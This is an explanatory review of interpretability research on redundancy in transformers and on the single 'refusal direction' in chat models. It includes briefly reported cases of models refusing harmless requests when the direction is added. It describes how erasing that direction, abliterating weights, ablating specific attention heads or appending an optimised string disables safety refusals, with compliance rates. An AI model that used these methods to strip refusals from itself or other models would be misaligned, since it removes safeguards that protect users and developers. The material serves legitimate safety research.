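# Is refusal in chat models controlled by a single direction, and does that count against redundancy in neural networks?

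## What does it mean to call a language model redundant?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions, but also to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network does, including how it refuses, in terms of its internal parts. How models refuse bears on an older question in that field, which is how redundant neural networks are. A network is redundant if a behaviour survives the loss of one part because other parts can do the same job. Between 2022 and 2024, several experiments in which researchers deliberately damaged language models suggested that the models are quite redundant. Refusal looked like an exception, because in 2024 researchers found that they could almost eliminate it by erasing a single direction from a model's internal activity.

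### Components and directions

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. An attention layer moves information between positions and consists of several parallel attention heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. A component is any part of the network that writes to the residual stream, such as a head, a whole attention layer or an MLP layer.

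McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the arrangement as z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l. The stream after layer l equals the stream before it plus the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP parts, so the final vector is the sum of everything the components wrote. The model rescales that vector to a standard size and converts it into logits, one score for each token that might come next. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component raised or lowered a given token's logit, which they call the component's direct effect.

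The vector at one position has thousands of entries in a modern model and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Its value on a particular input is an activation. A direction is a unit vector r, an arrow of length one, in the same space. The dot product r·x measures how far an activation x points along r, and therefore how strongly x expresses the property that r stands for. Researchers have to show, for each direction, that it stands for a property at all. A common way to find a candidate is to take the mean activation on each of two sets of prompts and subtract one from the other. For refusal, the difference-in-means direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones.

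Component ablation, one of three interventions that recur in this literature, removes or replaces one component's output to see how much the behaviour weakens without it. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over some reference text, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) preferred averages to zeros in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the usual level of a component's output.

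Directional ablation subtracts from the activations everything that lies along one direction:

x' = x − r(r·x)

If x = (3, 4) and r = (0.8, 0.6), then r·x = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, and 4.8 times r is (3.84, 2.88). Subtracting this from x leaves x' = (−0.84, 1.12), which has no component along r, since 0.8 × (−0.84) + 0.6 × 1.12 = 0. In two dimensions, this removes most of the vector, reducing its length from 5 to 1.4. In a space of thousands of dimensions, all the other dimensions at right angles to r are unchanged. The result may still be an activation that no real input would produce. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after directional ablation.

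The third intervention, activation addition (also called steering), adds a direction to see whether it causes a behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as x' = x + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the vector in the example becomes (4.6, 5.2) and its value along r rises from 4.8 to 6.8.

Component ablation removes everything one component wrote, along every direction, while directional ablation removes whatever lies along one direction, regardless of which component wrote it. A network might easily keep working after one kind of ablation and fail after the other.

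### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and ablation is the natural test. A part is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour. Experimenters test whether a group of components is sufficient by disabling everything outside the group and checking whether the model still performs the task. They test whether a direction is sufficient by adding it to activations on inputs that would not normally produce the behaviour and checking whether the behaviour appears.

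In a redundant model, a component can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and succeeds if either of them does. (A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.) C₁ is sufficient, since the model works with C₁ alone, but not necessary, since the model also works without it. An experimenter could therefore wrongly conclude that C₁ does nothing, because ablating it changes nothing, or that it is the whole mechanism, because it can do the job alone.

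For this reason, Wang and colleagues require a proposed circuit to be complete as well as to perform well. A circuit is complete if removing any set K of its components affects the circuit and the full model alike. C₁ fails this test because when K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, but the full model can still perform the task using C₂.

### The evidence for self-repair

That imaginary case is based on a real and surprising result. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56. They traced this ability to a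 circuit of 26 heads, or 28 in the published version of the paper. Three "name-mover" heads at the end of the circuit attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now promoted the right name. They called the eight with the largest influence after the knockout backup name movers. Four closely resembled the originals. On the intact model, two others copied both names equally, and the last two tended to copy the wrong one. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages robustness. They did not claim to have found every backup. When they searched for sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 87 per cent of the original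 logit gap.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind ruled out the dropout explanation by studying a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and compared each layer's direct effect before and after.

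Ablating most layers reduced the favoured token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect a reduction at least that large, and larger if later layers depended on the ablated one. After the loss of an attention layer, a later attention layer typically raised the favoured token's logit more than before, which the researchers named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers lower that logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. These two responses were strongest at middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation was systematic, accounting for 92 per cent of the variance in downstream changes at the layer with the closest fit. It was also incomplete, so the ablations still reduced the logit, but by much less than the direct effects implied.

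Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) asked whether self-repair also happens when single attention heads are removed, using ordinary text. Self-repair means that later components change after an earlier one is removed, making up for part of the loss. They measured it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the logit drops by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

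Rushing and Nanda ran this test on Pythia-1B, an open research model, using a million tokens of its training data, and repeated it on other model families and sizes. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was partial on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. They doubted that any single mechanism could explain all this, and identified two that explain some of it.

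One way a model compensates for a removed head is by rescaling, which has little to do with backups. Before computing logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shortens this vector, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever remains, including the other components' support for the right token. On average, this restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, an estimate that the two researchers who made it consider rough.

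They call the other mechanism anti-erasure. For example, an early head might add 1 to a logit, and a later neuron might respond to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct effect is 1. On many tokens, a handful of such neurons did much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but which neurons did so varied between prompts.

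Both mechanisms count as self-repair by the definition above, but they fit the definition of redundancy poorly because no other component takes over what the lost head did. The rescaling is a side effect of arithmetic, and in anti-erasure, a component that was suppressing the answer suppresses it less.

### Does anything take over?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go much further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that ablation releases an opposition already present in the network. To test this, they needed to turn a signal down gradually, because removing it outright yields only one measurement, which looks the same whether a component starts responding only when the signal is gone or always responds in proportion to the change.

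Their task was to judge statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false twin in otherwise identical wording. In four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They measured such a neuron's activation on both twins and then set it to chosen values along the line between them. The setting is the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the twin's value, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway and no longer separates true from false. A dormant backup should stay at its resting level until the signal fails, and then rise. A component with a standing response should trace a straight line,

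E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is its contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the neuron under test, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 downstream directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, which means that they helped more, or hindered less, as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, accounting for between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model.

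Such a line can hide which verdict a neuron supports. On true statements, one neuron in the Qwen model has a fitted contribution of about −2.9 in the intact model, −1.8 with the signal removed and −0.6 with the signal inverted, so it opposes the right verdict in all three cases. A researcher who ablated the signal would see the neuron's contribution improve by 1.2 and might well record this as compensation.

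Differences in dose may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. A standard ablation sets a component to a value that doesn't depend on the pair of prompts, so the dose varies between pairs. Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean gave an average dose of roughly λ = 0 over many pairs, but the dose in individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1, far outside the range where the relationship is linear.

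Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the name movers of GPT-2 small. A change to two of the name movers can affect ten heads of the published circuit, including one already known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven were backup name movers. The suppressing head had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the five backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

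The result is strong evidence against the view that a network detects damage and activates backup components in response, but weaker evidence against redundancy itself. A negative slope could also come from a head that always supports the right answer and supports it more when other heads stop. The linear fit also holds only within the range of natural activations, and even there the data curve slightly. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that barely responds in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would be a true backup, and that their results do not rule this out. They suggest that partial recovery after removing a refusal direction might also occur because components that normally counteract that direction do so less, but they offer this as a conjecture and have no experiment on refusal.

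*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same circuit and found evidence that other heads do supply the missing name. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This is hard to explain as heads merely ceasing to push against the right name, because the backups as a group already pushed towards it and afterwards pushed about three times as hard. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals, as one would expect if they cover for each other. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance when the normalisation was held fixed, so rescaling does not account for most of this growth.

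Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their normal output after removing the name movers, and the gap shrank by a further 0.57. This shows that the backups' response matters, but not whether it starts only when the name movers are removed or was present all along, because freezing a head would block either kind of response. That disagreement matters less for the question of redundancy, since other heads do the lost heads' work in both cases.

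Components can also take over lost work at the same time as others ease their opposition to the output. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence. The network recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from suppressing heads that eased off, 0.51 from the remaining heads and MLP layers, and the rest from normalisation. The 0.51 is a net sum, so it may also include some eased opposition.

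Repair in a small model is clearly a poor guide to repair in a large one, at least on this task. Gupta and colleagues compared models in the Pythia family after a loss of 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it and slightly more, but in the 12-billion model about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. Part of the reason is that the small model normally applied about 1.1 logits of suppression and the large one only 0.2, so the large model had less to release. The large model still had backups, because the damage grew by about 0.30 logits when the researchers prevented selected heads from responding.

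### The claim that refusal seemed to refute

The strongest version of the redundancy claim is that no small part of a network is indispensable to a behaviour. The experiments on self-repair support the weaker claim that a model can often lose a head, a few heads or a layer and keep most of its ability to retrieve a name or a fact. Some heads may be exceptions even to this. Rushing and Nanda remark that heads which perform very basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, do not seem to benefit from self-repair, though they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

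These experiments also removed components or altered single neurons, whereas a direction is one dimension among thousands and belongs to no single component. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that ablating one such direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, that adding it made models refuse harmless ones, and that it is therefore "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". If that is right, refusal depends on a very small part of the network that the rest cannot replace, and the strong claim is false.

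## What did the single-direction experiments find?

Arditi and colleagues began the project that led to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by looking for a refusal circuit like the one for names in GPT-2 small. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post previewing the paper, describes this attempt. Using standard methods, they identified the heads and neurons that contribute most to refusal and found "the rough outlines of a circuit", but they learned little from it. They then proposed that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that this feature makes the model refuse throughout its reply. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusal, and inserting it into a harmless conversation should cause refusal.

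### Choosing a direction

The 13 open chat models in the paper range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters: four Qwen models, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama-2 and two Llama-3. The Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse from example answers, while the Gemma and Llama models also learned from judgements of which answers are better. A result that holds for all of them is unlikely to depend on one company's training method.

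For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference in means at many places in the network. They tested each resulting candidate direction on a small validation set of other requests. They kept the direction that reduced refusal most when ablated, provided that adding it caused refusal and ablating it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests.

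The final tests used requests that had played no part in choosing the direction, so the results are not an accident of selection. They show that each model contains a direction with a strong effect, but not that every difference in means has that effect. *Single direction vs low rank refusal in small LLMs*, a 2026 replication on the smallest Qwen model, found that candidates from early layers differed a lot from one another and that the direction became stable only later in the network. For the April post, the team chose directions only by how well ablating them worked. Adding these same directions caused refusal, which selection cannot easily explain.

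### Removing it and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal by erasing it from the residual stream at every layer and token position, so that no component could write it back. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that covers ten kinds of misuse, including fraud, malware and harassment. All 13 models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers instead. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent.

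To test whether it is sufficient, they added the direction to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They added the whole difference between the two means, not a unit vector. If μ₁ is the harmful mean and μ₀ the harmless one, then

μ₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁,

so the addition moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. The models then refused most of the harmless requests, and often gave reasons. In an example from the post, Gemma 7B, when asked why gamification matters, replied that it has no place in education and can be harmful.

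Experimenters added the direction at only one layer but ablated it at every layer. Once added, the direction stays in the residual stream, but if it is erased at one layer, the next layer can write it back.

The researchers found the addition result unsurprising. Zou and colleagues had already raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in another model, Vicuna 13B, by adding a harmfulness direction. The ablation result was new. In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues had steered Llama-2 models with a refusal direction, which changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions but did little to stop refusals in free text.

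Other people have since reproduced both results. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a 2026 post on Llama-3.1 8B, reports that the model answered 97 of 100 harmful requests after ablation and refused 99 of 100 harmless ones after addition. The replication on the smallest Qwen model reached about 91 per cent compliance. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which covers 14 languages, reports that a direction found with English prompts also works in the others.

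### What counts as a refusal

All of these percentages depend on how the experimenter recognises a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used two scores. The refusal score checks whether a reply contains any of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier, which uses the request and the reply to classify the reply as harmful or not.

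The experiments needed both the phrase list and the safety classifier because neither is sufficient alone. The phrase list counts evasive or nonsensical replies as compliance if they contain no stock refusal phrase. The classifier can catch such replies, but it can't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt to help, and it also makes mistakes. After ablation, at least 14% of Llama-3 8B's replies contained no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. Some of these may be refusals in unusual words, and others may be failed attempts to comply.

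Matching replies against a phrase list also misclassifies some compliant replies as refusals. In the replication on Llama-3.1 8B, all three replies flagged as refusals after ablation were compliant. One of them only said that the importance of proper waste disposal "cannot be overstated". Before any intervention, the same list flagged the replies to 15 of the 100 harmless requests, and none of those was a real refusal either. In several, the model pointed out that the user had asked for help with an article or a list without supplying it. Correcting these errors makes the effect of the direction look larger.

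Phrase checks can also overstate the success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeatedly gave a model unchanged harmful requests. A phrase check put the success rate at 100 per cent, but a second language model that judged the content of the answers put it at 50 per cent, and the researchers' own informal reading put it at 42. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared phrase counts with an automatic judge on 42 models that had refusal removed by various methods. The two measures agreed closely on average, but they differed by 7 percentage points on a typical model, and either could be the higher.

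The evidence that the models stop declining is thus stronger than the evidence that they give competent harmful answers. Whether they decline is also more relevant to the question of redundancy, because a backup mechanism for refusal would make the model decline again. The competence of the answers matters more to an attacker.

### Side effects

If the direction carried only refusal, removing it would not change the model's other behaviour. Arditi and colleagues checked this by running four standard tests on copies of the models with the direction permanently removed. Three of these were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, ARC, which asks school science questions, and GSM8K, which sets arithmetic word problems. On these three, the altered models nearly always scored within the 99 per cent confidence interval of the originals, with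 Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the exceptions.

The fourth test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite a popular falsehood, and scores on it consistently fell. Among the largest models of each family, the drop ranged from 1.0 point for Llama-2 70B to 3.5 points for Yi 34B. The researchers point out that many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. The drop is plausibly part of the change in refusal rather than separate damage to the model's knowledge, but the test results alone can't confirm this.

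The good scores on MMLU and ARC are weaker evidence than they look, because picking a letter reveals little about how a model's behavior has changed. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which covers Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, argues that this answer format suppresses refusal. Tests that require longer work have found more damage. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four models that reason at length before answering generally did worse on harmless math and science problems after ablation, and the paper infers that the direction is partly entangled with general ability. Its directions came from the models' written reasoning rather than the end of the prompt, so its results are not directly comparable with the MMLU and ARC scores.

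Removing refusal may also change a model's disposition in ways that ability tests would not detect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) examined 21,600 decisions from original and "abliterated" models, which have the ablation built into their weights, in two model families. The abliterated models decided more optimistically in both families and used fewer words that express uncertainty. A loss of ability to follow instructions did not explain the shift.

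Some of the side effects could be due to the crude intervention. Ablation sets the value along the direction to zero, but Young notes that harmless requests normally have a nonzero value there, so ablation disturbs them too. Damage after ablation therefore does not prove that the model uses the same direction for refusing and for something else. Refusal seems to separate well from factual recall and short arithmetic, and less well from caution, optimism and long reasoning.

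### Where the effect weakens

The clearest exception in the original study involves system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested six of the altered models on requests from HarmBench, another public test set, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models answered.

| Altered model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
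|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its system prompt in place, Llama-2 7B still refused more than three-quarters of the requests, and the larger Llama-2 models refused more than nine in ten. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models, except that the 14-billion-parameter model answered somewhat more often with it. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the Llama-2 prompt contains an explicit instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content, while the Qwen prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant.

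A Llama-2 model with the direction erased can still refuse a harmful request when its instructions tell it to, so the direction is not necessary for every refusal. The model may just be following an instruction, as it would if a developer told it never to discuss football, but it is still refusing a harmful request.

Results for newer models vary more. Young removed a difference-in-means direction from ten models released between 2024 and 2026, and they still refused between 21 and 90 per cent of harmful requests. The procedure differed from the original in several ways, including a strict limit on how much it could alter ordinary output, and other procedures gave very different figures for the same models. The high refusal rates may therefore reflect incomplete removal more than a different kind of refusal. Even so, the near-total effect found in 2024 may not hold for untested models.

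The refusal direction is also more prominent in some model families than in others. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares it with the main axis along which alignment training changes a model's activations on harmful requests, after subtracting the change that also occurs on harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles), averaged over layers, was 0.86 for a Gemma model, 0.77 for a Llama model and 0.50 for a Qwen model. The refusal direction therefore captures less of what training changed in Qwen, although ablating it works well on the older Qwen models.

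### How much the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof that such a direction can be found, and they expect that better ways of finding it exist. They also don't claim to know what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, but it might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. Later work seems to support this caution. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

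They also argued that refusal is one-dimensional by plotting activations along their directions of greatest variation. A single axis separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and beyond a certain layer this axis coincided with the difference in means. The plot is weaker evidence than the interventions because it shows only how the two sets of prompts differ inside the model, and a model can represent a difference without using it to decide whether to refuse.

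The interventions show that, for these models and prompts, one direction is sufficient for refusal and close to necessary, but not that it is the only such direction. Erasing another direction might disable refusal just as well, and later researchers found whole cones of directions that control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* adds that different kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining a task beyond the model's abilities, have measurably different directions.

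Refusal may not be unusual in depending on a single direction. In a later comment on the April post, one of the paper's supervisors recalled having thought it "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to single directions. If so, an experimenter might be able to disable many behaviours by removing a single direction, including some that survive the loss of several attention heads.

The tests also don't show which components write the direction, or how many do. The replication on Llama-3.1 8B gives a hint that no single layer is indispensable. When a separate direction was erased at each layer, the model answered 97 of 100 harmful requests. It answered 98 when the layer whose direction had the strongest effect was left unchanged. Many components may therefore write along the refusal direction, each of them dispensable, even though the model can hardly refuse without the direction itself.

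## Why does refusal survive the loss of attention heads but not of one direction?

An attention head is one of many components that write to the residual stream. Any number of them can write along the same direction, and any later component can read from it. If many components write the refusal signal along one direction, a model could lose several heads and still refuse, yet stop refusing when an experimenter removes that direction from the residual stream.

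### One channel, many writers

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the residual stream to a wide radio band on which each component writes and reads in its own directions. One component can influence a later one if the directions it writes overlap with those the later one reads. Wang measures this overlap by the size of the cosine similarity between the two directions for a pair of neurons, and by a more general formula for heads. Wang scored every possible pair in seven models from their weights alone. Between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs overlapped far more or far less than chance would predict. The scores show which components could communicate, but not which ones do so on a given prompt.

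Because the residual stream is a sum, its value along any direction is also a sum. If w₁, w₂, … wₙ are the vectors that make up the stream x at some point, then

r·x = r·w₁ + r·w₂ + … + r·wₙ

Each term is the amount one component writes along the refusal direction r. Suppose that on a harmful request four heads write 3, 2, 2 and 1 units, and that the model refuses if the total is at least 4.

| Intervention | Total along the direction | Does the model refuse? |
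|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 | Yes |
| Remove the first head | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | Yes |
| Remove the first two heads | 2 + 1 = 3 | No |
| Remove the first two heads, and a later component adds 2 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| Erase the direction at every layer | 0 | No |

Refusal survives the loss of the attention head that writes most strongly to the refusal direction because the other heads still write more than enough to cause refusal. It survives the loss of two heads only when a later component compensates, as in the Hydra effect. The total signal is the same whether that component is a backup or what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, which pushes against refusal less once the signal weakens.

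Erasing the direction at every layer removes every component's contribution along it, including whatever a later component adds to make up for a loss. A model could therefore have many backups for refusal, and the experiment would remove their contributions too.

Unlike the example, real models have no known sharp threshold, and some of their terms are negative. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of models that reason before answering, identifies heads that reduce refusal. Ablating 3 per cent of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10 per cent.

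A single input can also make several heads fail together, without any change to the network. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi's team measured how much each head in a small Qwen model wrote along the refusal direction on harmful requests, and picked the top eight. They then appended to each request a string optimised to stop the model refusing. All eight heads wrote much less along the direction, because their attention shifted from the request to the string. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. The team tested only one model and one such string, but the result shows that having many heads write along the direction offers little protection if the same input can disrupt all of them.

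### What happens when experimenters remove heads

In *Refusal mechanisms*, which preceded the single-direction paper, Arditi and Obeso (2023) looked for the attention heads responsible for refusal in Llama-2 7B. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …", so that only the object differed. They ran the model on a harmless instruction while replacing selected activations with those from a harmful one, a technique called activation patching. To score refusal, they subtracted the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry".

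Most of the effect came from a few heads, which were enough to induce refusal. Patching just six of them made the model offer to help with a pie but warn that it could not provide a recipe with illegal ingredients. Doubling the six heads' contributions made it refuse outright to explain how to make a pie.

A reader then asked whether suppressing these heads would make the model answer harmful requests. Arditi replied in the comments that the team had tried both ablating the heads and replacing their outputs with those from harmless prompts. In both cases "the model still refuses strongly", which Arditi took as a sign that other pathways also trigger refusal. Arditi gave no figures, so refusal may have weakened somewhat, but the six heads were not necessary for it.

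The signal that those heads shared had a much larger effect. For each head, Arditi and Obeso took the difference between its mean output on harmful and on harmless prompts. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into one direction. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream did suppress refusal, in the same model that had kept refusing without the six heads. Removing the heads takes away only what they write, while subtracting the direction can also cancel what other components write along it. (Subtraction can push the total below zero, so it is a less precise test than erasing the direction.)

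It is unclear whether the six heads duplicate one another. One commenter suggested that each might detect a different kind of harm, so a head could be needed to refuse some requests but not others. Requests for instructions on making dangerous objects cannot settle this, because they cover only one kind of harm.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) provides the numbers missing from Arditi's comment. Frank ablated groups of heads in Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and had people label 33 replies to harmful requests per condition without knowing which condition each reply came from.

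| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| One head that seems to trigger refusal | 32 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

With so few replies, the small drops in the second, third and fourth rows could be chance, but the drop to 8 is too large for that. Phi-4-mini keeps refusing when it loses one head, or several in the same layer, but refuses much less often when it loses ten well-chosen heads from different layers. Which heads it loses matters more than how many, since losing the group of 26 reduced refusals less than losing the group of ten. In a small Gemma model, intervening on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30.

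*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. In the same Llama-2 7B model that Arditi and Obeso studied, disabling the most important head for each request raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4 to 64 per cent. In Vicuna 7B, the share rose from 27 to 55 per cent. Disabling a single head chosen for a whole set of requests raised the share in the Llama model to 72 per cent.

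The teams disagree partly because they chose attention heads differently. Arditi and Obeso looked for heads that could cause refusal when patched into a harmless prompt, whereas Zhou's team looked for heads whose removal changed the model's response most. These two methods may select different heads.

The method of ablation also matters. In their most effective test, Zhou's team made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it wrote an average of everything in the prompt. Scaling the head's output down to almost nothing had a weaker effect. If refusal failed only because it needed the head's contribution, scaling down the output should have worked at least as well, so the averaged output probably does some damage of its own. In the worked example, if the first head wrote −3 instead of 3, the total would be 2 and refusal would fail, although it survives when the head writes nothing.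 Zhou and colleagues did not measure the total along a refusal direction, so this is only one possible explanation. Their result still shows that a single malfunctioning head can disable refusal, and other researchers have since proposed training that spreads safety over more heads.

Two further studies also found that some heads matter more than others. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing selected refusal heads in a reasoning model reduced refusal more than removing random heads. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals for lack of knowledge, and reports that most heads write very little along either refusal direction. Ablating the heads common to both kinds of refusal had small and inconsistent effects on how far activations point along these directions.

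### Silencing components along one direction only

Removing an attention head also removes information that has nothing to do with refusal. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used a more selective method. They removed only the part of a component's output that lies along the refusal direction and left the rest unchanged. Their components were whole attention layers and MLP layers, not single heads.

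Researchers first found the point in each of four chat models where erasing the direction produced the most harmful answers, as measured by a later version of the Llama Guard classifier. They then looked for the components before that point that they had to mute to get the same effect. Testing every combination was impossible, so they started by muting all of them and repeatedly restored the one that seemed to matter least. They stopped when restoring any other component would have cut the rate of harmful answers by more than 5 percentage points.

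| Model | Components in the chosen set | Effect of muting the set | Effect of muting all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 (29%) | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Each effect is a percentage of the effect of erasing the direction from the whole stream. Siu's team call the chosen sets sufficient, by which they mean sufficient for *disabling* refusal. Each set is therefore necessary for refusal as a group, because the other components can't sustain refusal without it. The last column shows whether the set can sustain refusal alone, which it almost always can in Gemma and Phi.

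The chosen sets, however, supply only 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction, and the other components supply the rest in many small amounts. Gemma and Phi can therefore lose a large part of their usual refusal signal and still refuse almost as often. This is redundancy in the sense of a surplus, as when the model in the worked example loses its first head. It also suggests that refusal fails once the signal drops to about half its normal strength. That estimate is rough, because the shares come from intact models and muting some components may change what later ones contribute.

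In Qwen and Mistral, muting the components outside the chosen set had a larger effect. In Qwen, muting the chosen set has 91 per cent of the full effect, and muting the others has 35 per cent. If the two groups were backups for each other, muting either one alone would have little effect, so Qwen seems to need both groups on some requests. Its refusal signal is more widely distributed than in Gemma or Phi, but less redundant. Siu and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen and Mistral encode refusal more redundantly.

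In the paper's appendix on "extreme architectural redundancy", Siu's team muted all the candidate components except one, and repeated this for each component, before narrowing down the set. Refusal never noticeably returned. This shows only that no single component writes enough along the direction to restore refusal by itself. In the worked example, the strongest head alone would supply 3 units, which is below the threshold. Testing whether the model can still refuse without a given component requires muting only that one. Siu's team mention this case only when they explain why they did not build their sets up from nothing. They say that a single muted component is a "non-functional" starting point, at which refusal is "not yet overcome". If so, no single attention or MLP layer before the chosen point is necessary for refusal in these models.

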